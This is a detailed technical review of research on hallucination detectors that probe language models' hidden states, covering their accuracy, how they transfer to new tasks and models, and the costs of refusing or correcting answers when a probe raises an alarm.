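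An AUC of 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72) is above chance, so the hidden states may contain some information about truth beyond recall. The probe may instead have detected something simpler, such as whether the prompt asked for a date or a mother's name, which would help it predict errors if the model was more often right about one of them.

*Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* provides some evidence for a weak error signal separate from uncertainty. It compares confident wrong answers with confident right ones on multiple-choice questions and finds 255 features in Llama 3.1 8B that are associated with error but not with uncertainty. The differences were less than 0.8 standard deviations, compared with more than 6 for the strongest uncertainty features. Under a looser definition of confidence, only 7.5% of the 255 features stayed in the same category.

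*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* suggests that probes also use information in the answer itself. In 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the researchers blocked attention to the key words of the question and checked whether a probe's classification of the answer changed. It often changed for popular subjects but tended to stay the same for obscure ones, even when the model was given the answer without any question. A probe that detected only failed recall should not work without a question, because there would be nothing to recall. Perhaps guessed answers have recognisable features, such as unusually common names. These would help a probe catch unassociated hallucinations, but not wrong answers that look normal, such as "Chicago" for a birthplace.

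### Surnames that predict birthplaces

Cheang and colleagues could only study associations that their models had already learned. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, created associations of known strength. They invented 20,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city, and trained small models on biographies of half of them. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined an attribute; otherwise, they drew the attribute at random. With 100 cities, about 90% of the people with a given surname would come from the same city if ρ was 0.9, compared with about 1% if ρ was 0.

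Some detectors worked well when ρ, the strength of the correlation between surname and city, was 0. As ρ increased, linear probes, perplexity, two measures of entropy and an attention-based detector all got worse, and at 0.9 most performed poorly. The same happened when Wang and colleagues trained SmolLM2-1.7B, a model already trained on ordinary text, on the biographies. Since they changed only ρ, their results are better evidence that the correlation caused the decline than a comparison of naturally occurring errors would be. However, a surname that predicts a city 90% of the time is a stronger cue than most real names.

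When correlations were stronger, models trained to answer "I don't know" when asked about unfamiliar people refused fewer of these questions and recalled fewer facts about familiar people. Models with a billion parameters had the same problem as models with 100 million.

Wang and colleagues proved, in a simplified mathematical model, that a learner must pick up such correlations to generalise well. If a learner only memorised its training examples, its hallucinations would be easy to detect because it would have no confident answer to new questions, but it would also be useless for answering them.

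They then tested whether the pattern also appears in larger models, using SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. Since they could not set ρ there, they estimated the strength of an association from Wikipedia:

J = articles mentioning both / articles mentioning either

J measures how often the entities in the question and those in the model's most common answer appear in the same articles. If 40 articles mention both and 200 mention at least one, J is 0.2. On GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, every detector, including the linear probe, got worse as J increased. Most were barely better than chance on the fifth of questions with the highest J. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 through an online interface, so they had no hidden states to probe. They instead measured the models' stated confidence and the agreement among ten answers, and both rose with J.

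This part of the evidence is weaker. Two names can appear together because the answer is right, and questions with a high J may differ from the rest in other ways, such as difficulty.

### When one keyword outweighs the rest

A model can also answer a question wrongly when it has learned the facts needed to answer correctly. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) asked a model whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart was the musician associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with an act called the All-Stars. Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the answer is Stewart, but the model chose Clapton. Tong and colleagues suggest that both musicians fit the record label but the model links it more strongly to Clapton, and this link outweighs the rest of the question.

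To test this explanation, they used ScientistQA, a set of questions in which a model chooses between two scientists. They replaced the input vectors of one keyword at a time, such as an award or a university, with an average vector and measured how much the model's preference between the two candidates changed. The average change in log-probability per token was 0.45 for wrong answers and 0.50 for right ones, so strong dependence on one keyword is not by itself a sign of error.

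In a second experiment, Tong and colleagues invented 50 pairs of people who shared several facts, then continued training three models on text that mentioned one shared fact more often for one person than for the other. The more uneven the exposure, the more that fact shifted the model's choice towards the person it had appeared with most. From the least to the most uneven exposure, the shift grew from 0.03 to 0.23 in Qwen2.5, from 0.01 to 0.56 in Ministral 3, and from almost zero to 0.06 in Llama 3.2.

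Their detector removes an influential keyword and retests the remaining ones. If the original answer was wrong, removing the misleading keyword often lets the evidence for the right answer outweigh the evidence for the wrong one. If the original answer was right, the removal tends to leave no answer clearly favored. A trained classifier uses these changes to predict whether the original answer was wrong. The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.1 8B. The first column covers cases where the model had correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts.

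| Detector | ScientistQA, facts known | ScientistQA, all | TriviaQA | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword removal | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Best of three hidden-state detectors | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| SAPLMA | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

When the model knew the facts, the three hidden-state detectors scored between 0.57 and 0.73, far below keyword removal. On school maths, where an error can arise at any of several steps, the best hidden-state detector did better. Keyword removal also needs a second candidate answer for comparison and many extra passes through the model. Ranking the keywords and testing only the most promising requires fewer passes, with little loss of accuracy.

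Tong and colleagues also sorted errors by their apparent cause. They attributed 48% of the errors on TriviaQA to wrong knowledge, meaning that the model had learned the wrong fact. A probe that detected only missing knowledge should fail on these, yet SAPLMA's overall AUC was 0.84. A detector's overall AUC is the average of its AUCs for each kind of error, weighted by how common each kind is. So even if SAPLMA had separated every other error from correct answers perfectly, it would need an AUC of about 0.66 on the wrong-knowledge errors to reach 0.84. This estimate assumes that the scores and the labels cover the same answers, and Tong and colleagues treat the labels only as a rough diagnosis. But it is close to the 0.69 that Cheang and colleagues measured for associated hallucinations.

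### Right answers that the model never writes

Other experiments suggest that hidden states contain more than a record of successful recall. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that disappear when the question is rephrased from those that recur with any wording. If rephrasing produces the right answer, the model must already have had the knowledge.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues looked for correct answers that a model can recognise but doesn't write. They define a model's knowledge of a fact relative to a way of scoring answers:

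K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

One study asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. It sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the reference answer if it was not among them. It then scored every answer with a linear probe and with three measures based on the model's output, including p(True). The metric used to evaluate these scores is much like an AUC computed within one question.

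The probe gave the highest K for all three models and all four kinds of fact. Its K was on average 40% higher than that of the best output measure, ranging from 14% higher for Llama 3 8B to 57% higher for Gemma 2 9B. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong answer even though the model never wrote the reference answer in 1,000 attempts.

When asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. BMW makes an engine also called the B58.

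| Answer | Correct | Probability of writing it | Probe's score for correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.002 |

The two right and four wrong answers form eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The output probabilities rank three of the pairs correctly and the probe ranks all eight, so K is 0.375 for the probabilities and 1 for the probe. "BMW" looks like an associated hallucination, produced by the strong link between "B58" and the engine, but the probe still gave it a low score.

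This is consistent with the poor results on associated hallucinations, because ranking answers to one question is easier than judging single answers to many different questions. The detectors that Cheang and colleagues tested had to do the harder task. Gekhman and colleagues point out that a probe can classify single answers well by detecting uncertainty, while ranking rival answers is more likely to require knowledge of the fact. They also trained their probe mostly on questions the model could answer correctly, pairing each right answer with a wrong one so that the probe learned to tell them apart.

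A probe can rank right answers above wrong ones and still be poor at flagging errors. All six scores in the Volvo example are below 0.5, so a system with that threshold would flag both right and wrong answers. Choosing the answer with the highest score avoids this problem, but when Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose from the 1,000 samples, accuracy was only 23.7%, compared with 21.2% for the model's usual answer. It reached 32.0% when they added the reference answers to the samples.

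## Whether a probe works on new tasks, documents and models

Most of the scores in earlier sections come from test questions that resemble the training questions. *OpenHalDet*, for example, trained a separate probe for each of its datasets. A company that puts a probe in a product can't match the training data to the questions in this way, because users ask about anything and paste in unlabelled documents. Such text is out-of-distribution for the probe, and the probe's advantage over simpler detectors may disappear. Token probabilities need no training set, so they are a natural fallback when the topic changes.

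Two earlier results suggested that probes can transfer poorly. Obeso and colleagues' trivia-trained probes lost about 0.10 AUC on long text, and Kossen and colleagues found that accuracy probes did worse than SEPs on new datasets.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Orgad and colleagues ran this test on every pair of their ten datasets. For each target dataset, they chose the token and layer that worked best on it, trained probes at that position on each of the other nine datasets, and tested them on the target. Choosing the position requires labelled examples from the target, so the test is a little easier than real use.

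They reported the larger of the AUC and 1 minus the AUC, so a probe with an AUC of 0.30 counts as 0.70. This is reasonable for testing whether two tasks share a signal, since they can share one even if its direction is reversed. But a company without labels wouldn't know to reverse the scores, and its system would mostly flag correct answers. As in *OpenHalDet*, the rule also makes weak detectors look better than they are.

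Most pairs scored above 0.5 on all four models, but the transferred probes rarely did better than the lowest logit among the exact answer tokens, which was Orgad and colleagues' best detector based on output scores. (A logit is the raw score that a model converts into a token's probability.) Subtracting that detector's AUC removed most of the apparent transfer, so the scores above 0.5 are weak evidence for a general truth signal.

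The next table gives the baselines for transferred probes on Mistral 7B Instruct. The first column of AUCs is for probes trained and tested on the same dataset.

| Dataset | Probe trained on this dataset | Lowest logit |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| HotpotQA | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Film roles | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| HotpotQA with documents | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Google search questions with documents | 0.86 | 0.69 |
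| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Winobias (pronouns) | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Winogrande (pronouns) | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Inference between sentences | 0.93 | 0.54 |

A transferred probe with an AUC of 0.72 on TriviaQA would look respectable next to 0.5, but it would be worse than the logit.

Some transfer between similar tasks remained after the subtraction. Probes transferred among TriviaQA, HotpotQA and film roles, which all require recalling facts, and among the two pronoun tests and sentence inference, which require common sense. The transfer in the first group is more impressive, because the probes beat logits that had AUCs of 0.74 to 0.77, whereas logits were barely better than guessing on the common-sense tasks. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several signals of correctness, each tied to a skill. They can't explain why probes transferred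 better from trivia to arithmetic than from arithmetic to trivia.

They also suggest that the transferred probes mostly picked up information already in the logits. The subtraction doesn't prove this, since two detectors with the same AUC can catch different errors. If they do, combining them would work better than using either alone.

### Training on 41 datasets

*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, by Liu and colleagues, argues the opposite. A hyperplane is the flat boundary at which a linear probe switches from "true" to "false", and a universal one would work for every kind of task.

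Liu and colleagues first confirmed that a probe trained on one dataset can do poorly on others. A logistic regression probe trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about misconceptions, classified 82% of held-out TruthfulQA answers correctly but only 54% of the answers in eight other datasets. Asking the model whether each answer was correct was 63% accurate on those eight.

Liu and colleagues thought the probe had learned peculiarities of TruthfulQA, and that more varied training data would make it learn something general. They collected 49 datasets covering 17 tasks, trained on 41 of them, and tested on the other eight, which belong to three tasks absent from the training data. Their probe takes its input from attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block, rather than from a layer's hidden state. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 of these heads. They trained a small probe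 on each head, kept the best one or two heads for each training dataset, and joined the outputs of those heads as input for the final probe.

The table gives average accuracy on the three unseen tasks, where guessing would score about 50% on most datasets.

| Method, Llama 2 7B | Factual questions | Summaries | Sentence completion | All eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-of-means probe | 71% | 74% | 68% | 70% |
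| Logistic regression probe | 71% | 72% | 66% | 69% |
| Asking the model | 69% | 66% | 59% | 65% |
| Probability of the answer | 65% | 57% | 60% | 61% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 74% | 82% | 78% | 78% |

The difference-of-means probe improved on asking the model by seven to nine points for summaries and sentence completion, but by less than two for factual questions. It averaged 77% on Mistral 7B, 13 points above the better of the two untrained methods, and 74% on Llama 2 13B, only one point above. The variety of datasets mattered much more than the number of examples from each, since ten per dataset worked about as well as 800.

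The two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions. Both found that a probe trained on one dataset transfers badly. Liu and colleagues then showed that training on dozens of datasets helps, a remedy that Orgad and colleagues suggest but did not try.

The papers also tested different kinds of error. Orgad and colleagues used answers that the probed model had written. Liu and colleagues used wrong options from multiple-choice questions, descriptions with swapped details, and false answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These errors may be easier to detect from a model's hidden states than the model's own mistakes. Output probability was also a weaker baseline in Liu and colleagues' test, because it measured how likely the model was to write someone else's text and needed a threshold set on a different task. The probe's nine-point lead over output probability in the table is therefore weak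 evidence that it would outperform the logit on a model's own answers.

An accuracy of 70% also doesn't show that there is a single truth signal. The final probe is a weighted sum over heads chosen for different datasets, so it may combine several skill-specific signals. Some of these signals must be useful on unseen tasks, because the probe does better than guessing, but it still misclassifies 30% of statements, so its boundary is far from universal.

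### From planted errors to natural ones

Transfer matters just as much for contextual hallucinations. Natural errors take a lot of work to find and mark, so one alternative is to train a probe on errors planted in correct text. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* tested whether this works. Llama 2 13B summarised news articles, continued conversations using a supplied fact, and described restaurants from a list of attributes. Three annotators marked the unsupported words in each response, and a word counted as hallucinated if at least two marked it.

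The planted errors in the news task were mistakes that people had inserted into reference summaries. For the other two tasks, the experimenters changed the source so that a correct response no longer matched it. For example, if a restaurant's list of attributes no longer includes "pub", a description that calls it a pub becomes unsupported.

The table gives F1 scores for whole responses. The probe combines a weighted average of hidden states over the response with the predictions from every layer. The last row shows a detector that flags responses at random, using the rate that gave the best F1 on validation data. Its scores are high when most responses contain an error.

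| Training errors | Test errors | News summaries | Conversations | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Natural | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Planted | Natural | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Natural | Planted | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Planted | Planted | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Random flagging | Natural | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

Probes trained on natural errors did well on natural errors, beating an additional expert annotator who scored 0.55, 0.89 and 0.79 against the labels of the other three annotators. Probes trained on planted errors found planted errors almost perfectly in two of the tasks but lost most of this ability on natural ones. For restaurants, they did no better than random flagging. For news, they scored 0.66, barely more than the 0.64 of a detector that used only the summary's probability. The news result may exaggerate the problem, because the planted set was smaller and its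 creators had defined errors differently. This doesn't apply to the other two tasks, where the training sets were the same size.

A high score on planted errors is weak evidence that a probe will catch the errors a model makes itself. The same is true of a high score on the false statements supplied in early probe tests.

The experimenters also trained probes on one of the three tasks and tested them on another, using equal amounts of training data, and concluded that transfer was poor. On conversations, probes trained on the other tasks scored 0.81 to 0.84, compared with 0.93 for a probe trained on conversations and 0.79 for random flagging. On restaurants, the probe trained on conversations scored 0.71, the same as random flagging, and the probe trained on news scored only 0.06.

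The news summaries are an exception. Probes trained on the other two tasks scored 0.65 and 0.67 on them, close to the 0.70 of a probe trained on news and far above the 0.43 of random flagging.

The F1 score of 0.06 may also be due more to the threshold than to a weak signal. About 28% of the news summaries contained an error, compared with 54% of the restaurant descriptions. A probe trained on the summaries could rank the descriptions well and still have an F1 close to zero if it scored nearly all of them below the threshold. The paper reports no AUC for these tests, so we can't tell how well the probe ranked them.

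### Recognising the task instead of the error

A probe can also appear to detect errors when it only detects the type of task. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found this problem in results on RAGTruth, a set of nearly 18,000 responses in which people marked contextual hallucinations.

RAGTruth has three tasks: answering questions from documents, summarising news, and describing a business from structured data. In one example of the last task, the data on an Indian restaurant in Santa Barbara lists WiFi as "no", but Llama 2 7B's description praises the restaurant's free WiFi. In the test set, 123 of Llama 2 7B's 150 business descriptions contained an error, compared with 52 of its 150 answers and 51 of its 150 summaries.

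Dubanowska and colleagues therefore tried a rule that ignores the response and flags every business description. It caught 54% of the errors (123 of 226) and left 88% of the correct responses unflagged (197 of 224). The AUC of a yes-or-no detector is the average of these two shares, here 0.71. ReDeEP, the detector that compares how much a response draws on the documents and on stored facts, had an AUC of 0.73.

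The next table separates the tasks. Within one task, the rule gives every response the same score, so its AUC is 0.50.

| Detector, Llama 2 7B | All tasks together | Questions | Business descriptions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every business description | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Linear probe | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

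ReDeEP's score drops sharply when the comparison is within a single task, and an ordinary linear probe does better on all three tasks. The linear probe's score also drops a lot, so part of its overall score must have come from differences between the tasks. A probe can easily detect such differences. Business descriptions are the only task with data in JSON, a computer format, and a probe that Dubanowska and colleagues trained to recognise this task made no ranking errors.

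They then trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The AUCs were close to chance, at 0.51 for the linear probe, 0.52 for ReDeEP and 0.55 for SAPLMA. ReDeEP has no trained weights, but its settings need tuning and did not transfer either. On Dolly, another set of responses based on documents, its AUC with Llama 3 8B was 0.62 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.50 with settings tuned on RAGTruth.

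The linear probe's failure is less certain than it looks. In the transfer tests, its reported AUC almost always equals its recall, which suggests that Dubanowska and colleagues computed the AUC from the probe's yes-or-no decisions instead of its scores. If a probe scores every new response above the threshold, an AUC computed this way is 0.5 even if the probe ranks every response correctly. This doubt doesn't apply to SAPLMA, whose AUC and recall differ widely.

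### Probes on an observer model

A probe can also transfer between text-generating models. If the probe runs on a separate observer model, a company can switch the model that writes its text and keep the same probe, as long as it keeps the same observer. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* tested observer models in 2023 by running text from Llama 2 13B through the 7B and 70B versions. Probes on the three models found errors about equally well. Cross-model tests by Obeso and colleagues gave broadly similar results for invented names and dates.

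In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) built a detector in which an observer model reads a source text followed by one or more sentences that may contradict it. A linear probe takes the observer's hidden state at the final full stop as input. With Gemma 2 9B as the observer, the probe had an F1 of 0.99 on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles and 0.97 on summaries of BBC articles. A probe trained on either news set performed almost as well on the other. In the same kind of test, a detector that counted summary words that did not appear in the article fell from 0.78 to 0.42.

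These scores are probably much higher than the probe would reach on natural errors. GPT-4.1 models wrote both the correct and the false sentences, with instructions to include a made-up detail in the false ones and to use only information from the article in the correct ones. A probe could therefore score well by detecting details that are not in the article. Transfer between the two news sets would not reveal this, because both were written with the same instructions.

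O'Neill and colleagues found further support for that reading when they ran the probe on a million passages of ordinary text. The lowest-scoring passages consistently contained repetition, such as quoted forum posts and religious formulas. When they pushed a smaller Gemma model's hidden states strongly towards the low end of the scale, 84% of its summaries became repetitive.

O'Neill and colleagues' own dataset, ContraTales, is a better test because its errors are contradictions, which need not add any new detail. In one story, a man who has been bald for ten years goes for a haircut. The probe's F1 was 0.75 with the 9B observer and up to 0.84 with the 27B one. They then trained the 9B observer on 1,000 stories with correct endings and refitted the probe, which raised its F1 to 0.89. This suggests that an observer can adapt to a new kind of text without new examples of errors. They did not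 report how well a probe trained on news works on these stories.

Rathmayr and colleagues trained their probe on natural errors, using the human labels in RAGTruth. The probe averages the observer's hidden states over all tokens of the response, at a layer near the middle, and never reads the states of the documents directly. Averaging raised AUC by at least 0.07 over reading any single token they tried. With four observers of 3 to 14 billion parameters, AUC ranged from 0.879 to 0.894, so the smallest was nearly as good as the largest. The smallest observer took 60 milliseconds to read a response, and the largest took 198.

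Asking the same observers whether any part of the response was unsupported worked much worse, with AUCs of 0.42 to 0.73. Rathmayr and colleagues tried only one prompt, so a different prompt might narrow the gap.

They also tested whether the probe needs training examples from the model it checks. RAGTruth contains responses from six models, and leaving one model's responses out of training changed average AUC by no more than 0.004. All six models respond to the same source documents, so the probe might still have benefited from seeing those documents in training. Removing those documents too lowered AUC by only 0.003. The uncertainty is about ±0.02. All six models date from 2023, so the test doesn't cover text from current models.

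RAGTruth's differences between tasks also inflate these scores, as Rathmayr and colleagues acknowledge. The best probe's AUC falls from 0.894 to 0.859 when they compute it within each task and average the results, and to 0.857 when they do the same for each text-generating model. Even these figures may be somewhat high, because within a task the probe can still score higher by detecting which model wrote a response. GPT-4 made errors in 9% of its responses and Mistral 7B in 56%.

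Moving to new documents had a larger effect than moving to a new model. Rathmayr and colleagues tested the probes on HaluEval, a separate benchmark, without training them further.

| HaluEval task | AUC across the four observers |
|---|---|
| Answering questions | 0.84–0.94 |
| Conversations | 0.68–0.80 |
| Summaries | 0.64–0.70 |

The result for questions contrasts with the near-random transfer that Dubanowska and colleagues measured from RAGTruth to SQuAD. Their linear probe read only the last token and was trained on fewer responses, and their way of computing AUC may have understated its performance. The two test sets also differ, so it isn't clear how much each factor contributed. The lower scores on conversations may be because RAGTruth contains none. But AUC also fell by 0.10 to 0.17 on summaries, which RAGTruth does contain, so a probe can weaken even between datasets for nominally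 the same task.

More training data of the wrong kind doesn't make up for this. Rathmayr and colleagues also trained probes on 100,000 to 429,000 question-answering examples, labelled for correctness and without documents. On RAGTruth, these probes had AUCs of only 0.64 to 0.72. They also differed in other ways, including lower numerical precision, but the AUC gap was still at least 0.08 after accounting for the largest of these differences. Loading the observer at a different precision from the one used in training lowered AUC by 0.02 to 0.16.

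### Models that write out their reasoning

The transfer tests above mostly use older models that answer without long written reasoning. Many current models write thousands of tokens of reasoning first, which could make errors harder to detect from the hidden state at the answer. If a model states a wrong date early on and then reasons correctly from it, the final answer is consistent with the reasoning before it. The hidden state at the answer may then resemble that of a well-supported answer, even if the hidden state at the wrong date indicated an error.

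One possible remedy is to probe each step as the model writes it, and *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* trains probes to do this. Those probes learn from labelled reasoning steps, so they don't show whether a probe trained on short answers also works on long reasoning. Orgad and colleagues found that transfer depends on whether the tasks need similar skills, which gives some reason to expect that long reasoning would need new labels.

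## What happens when a system acts on the alarm

A system can respond to a probe's alarm by highlighting the claim for the reader, refusing to answer, or having the model correct itself. If the alarm is false, the system casts doubt on a correct claim, withholds a correct answer, or has the model revise a correct one. AUC does not measure how many of the alarms will be false.

### Alarms in a reply with 60 entities

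Suppose a long reply contains 60 names, dates and numbers, and 6 of them are false. At 70% recall and a 10% false positive rate, roughly what the LoRA probes of Obeso and colleagues achieved on long text, a probe flags on average 4.2 of the 6 false entities and 5.4 of the 54 true ones. Fewer than half of its alarms are right. In general,

precision = r·q / (r·q + f·(1 − q))

where r is recall, f is the false positive rate and q is the share of entities that are false. The table repeats the calculation for a better model that invents only 2% of its entities.

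| Share of entities that are false | False entities | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 44% |
| 2% | 1.2 | 0.8 | 5.9 | 13% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes, because most of the entities are true in both cases. But a reader who checks the better model's alarms has to look up about eight claims to find one error. To raise precision to 50% for that model, the false positive rate would have to fall to 1.4% with no loss of recall, but a higher threshold lowers both the false positive rate and recall. Rathmayr and colleagues therefore advise choosing a new threshold for text whose error rate differs from the test set's.

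Even a reply with no errors would get six false alarms on average. If false alarms were independent, only about one such reply in 550 would get none. A system that stopped at the first alarm would almost never finish a long reply, so this approach is realistic only for short answers.

### Refusing to answer

Obeso and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They used LoRA probes with the strong KL penalty, which leaves the model's writing nearly unchanged, and scored every token as the model wrote it. If any token's score passed the threshold, the system stopped and replied that it didn't know. The table gives their results at a threshold of 0.5. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

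| Model | Questions attempted | Accuracy on attempted questions | Right answers lost | Wrong answers avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% → 2% | 20% → 49% | 46% | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% → 19% | 28% → 50% | 55% | 83% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 30% → 8% | 19% → 38% | 48% | 80% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60% → 9% | 9% → 23% | 61% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79% → 11% | 6% → 11% | 71% | 87% |

On every model, the probe removed a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones, and accuracy on attempted questions roughly doubled or more than doubled. But the system lost about half or more of the right answers, and Obeso and colleagues call this trade-off impractical for real use.

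For the 70B model, right answers fell from 21% of all questions to 10%, and wrong answers fell from 55% to 9%. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, this is much better than answering without the probe, but only about as good as refusing every question, because the remaining right and wrong answers nearly cancel out.

These questions were very hard for the models, which favours refusing. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 easier questions correctly, and the probe again stops 55% of right answers and 83% of wrong ones. It would then stop about 8 wrong answers and 49 right ones. The probe might stop fewer right answers on easy questions, where the model is more confident, but errors would have to be very harmful to justify a trade-off close to this one.

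### Correcting one claim at a time

In long text, a system can act on a single claim and keep the rest of the reply. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, built such a system at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. It runs on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and starts with two probes:

- A locating probe decides, for each token, whether it belongs to the same entity as the token before. It is a small four-layer transformer that reads the hidden states at layer 20.
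- A judging probe reads the hidden states of the whole entity at layers 20 and 30 and estimates the probability that the entity is false.

To train them, Prasad and colleagues used about five million entities from 76,849 replies to the LongFact++ prompts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, checked each entity twice and found 23% unsupported. If the two checks disagreed, the entity was labelled as having insufficient information. Unlike Obeso and colleagues, they did not count entities with this label as hallucinations.

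When the judging probe's score reaches 0.7, the system asks Gemma, in a separate conversation, to keep, correct or retract the claim. Any correction or retraction starts with words such as "actually, let me check that" and goes into the reply straight after the claim, and Gemma continues writing from there. The system acts through text instead of shifting hidden states. Roy and colleagues had tried shifting hidden states without success.

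### Why live accuracy looks lower

On validation data, the judging probe had an AUC of 0.94. In live use, with corrections inserted, the system had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.56, so it missed almost half of the false entities. Prasad and colleagues name two differences between the settings. They trained the probes on hidden states from the original Gemma, but the live system reads those of a version that was trained further. The judging probe also has to rely on the spans the locating probe finds, whereas in validation it used spans marked by Gemini. If the locating probe skips an entity or cuts it off too early, the judging probe can't correct the error.

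The first difference explains only a small part of the low recall. In the paper's full results, the probes caught 62% of false entities when they ran on the original Gemma, whose hidden states they had been trained on. Recall was 61% on the further-trained model without inserted corrections and 56% with them. Most of the shortfall must therefore come from the locating step, the threshold or the test prompts, which covered only biographies, medicine, citations and law.

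The threshold alone could explain much of the low recall, because a probe with an AUC of 0.94 can have a recall of 0.56 if its threshold is strict. Prasad and colleagues did not tune the threshold of 0.7 for this test. At that threshold, the probe produced only 0.9 false alarms per reply among about 50 entities that Gemini had not marked false, a false positive rate of about 1.8%.

The precision of 85% also depends on how often Gemma is wrong. With corrections inserted, about 16% of the entities in its replies were false. At the same recall and false positive rate, precision would be 77% if 10% of entities were false and 39% if 2% were.

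The recall figure covers only errors that Gemini found. When the probes flagged a claim that Gemini had not marked, Gemini checked it again, and the alarm counted as correct if the claim was false. Errors that both Gemini and the probes missed are not counted, so true recall is probably lower.

### Where the 58% reduction comes from

Prasad and colleagues report that the whole system reduced hallucinations by 58%. The next table shows the average number of false entities per reply, based on the paper's counts.

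| Stage | False entities per reply | Reduction, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | – |
| After further training, no corrections inserted | 15.8 | 10 |
| With corrections inserted as Gemma writes | 9.6 | 35 |
| After subtracting resolved errors and adding spoiled true claims | 7.4 | 13 |

The first 10 points come from training, after which Gemma hallucinates less even when no probe is running. Its replies contain as many entities as before, so the improvement doesn't come from saying less.

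The 35 points come from how inserted corrections affect the text that follows. If the model corrects a wrong date early on, it is less likely to build further errors on that date, and the corrections may also make it more careful in general. Replies with corrections contained about 7% fewer entities, which explains only a small part of the drop. Much of this effect doesn't need training. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's own summary, reports that inserting corrections written by the original Gemma already reduced errors in the surrounding text by 24.9%. A test that inserted expressions of doubt at random would show how much of the effect depends on the probes finding the right claims.

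Only the last 13 points come from resolving the flagged errors. Gemma replaced 22% of them with the right fact and properly retracted 36%, leaving 42% unresolved. A finished reply with 9.6 false entities therefore had about 1.2 corrected and 1.9 retracted, while 6.5 were still presented as true. Retractions count as full successes in the 58% resolved, although they don't give the reader the right fact.

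False alarms cancel part of this gain. Before training, Gemma kept 29% to 44% of the true claims that the probes had wrongly flagged. After training, it kept almost none and changed or withdrew the rest, probably because Prasad and colleagues rewarded only corrections and retractions, so Gemma gained nothing by defending a claim.

This would be a problem for a model that makes fewer errors. If 2% of the entities in the same 60-entity reply were false, and the rates were the same as in the live system, the system would resolve about 0.4 errors and spoil about 1.1 true claims. If we ignore the effect on later text, corrections do more good than harm only when more than about 5% of the entities are false.

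A bad correction also disrupted the whole reply in about 3% of cases. In one reply about a real Supreme Court case, *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, Gemma wrote that it knew of no such case. It then alternated between describing the case and retracting what it had just written.

To reach the 58% reduction, the system generates 32 candidate corrections for each alarm. It takes the most common action among them and keeps the candidate that another probe scores highest. With about six alarms per reply and about 180 tokens per candidate, this adds roughly 36,000 tokens per reply, compared with 5,000 for sampling methods that generate ten extra 500-token answers. With a single candidate per alarm, the total reduction is still about 57%.

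Gemini graded both the training labels and the final results, so the system may have learned some of Gemini's mistakes and been scored as correct for repeating them. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 labels and grades by hand but don't give an agreement rate.

### Probes as a source of rewards

The further training was reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs, each output gets a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Rewarding factual accuracy normally takes a lot of work because someone has to check every output. Prasad and colleagues trained two more probes to imitate Gemini's grades, one for corrections and one for retractions, and used the probes' scores as the main part of the reward.

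Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps took 12.4 hours on 128 GPUs and cost $3,818. Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064, about 90 times as much. They multiplied 32,768 graded outputs per step by 300 steps and by a search fee of $35 per thousand requests. They left out Gemini's other charges, but they also assumed that training with Gemini's more accurate grades would take just as many steps.

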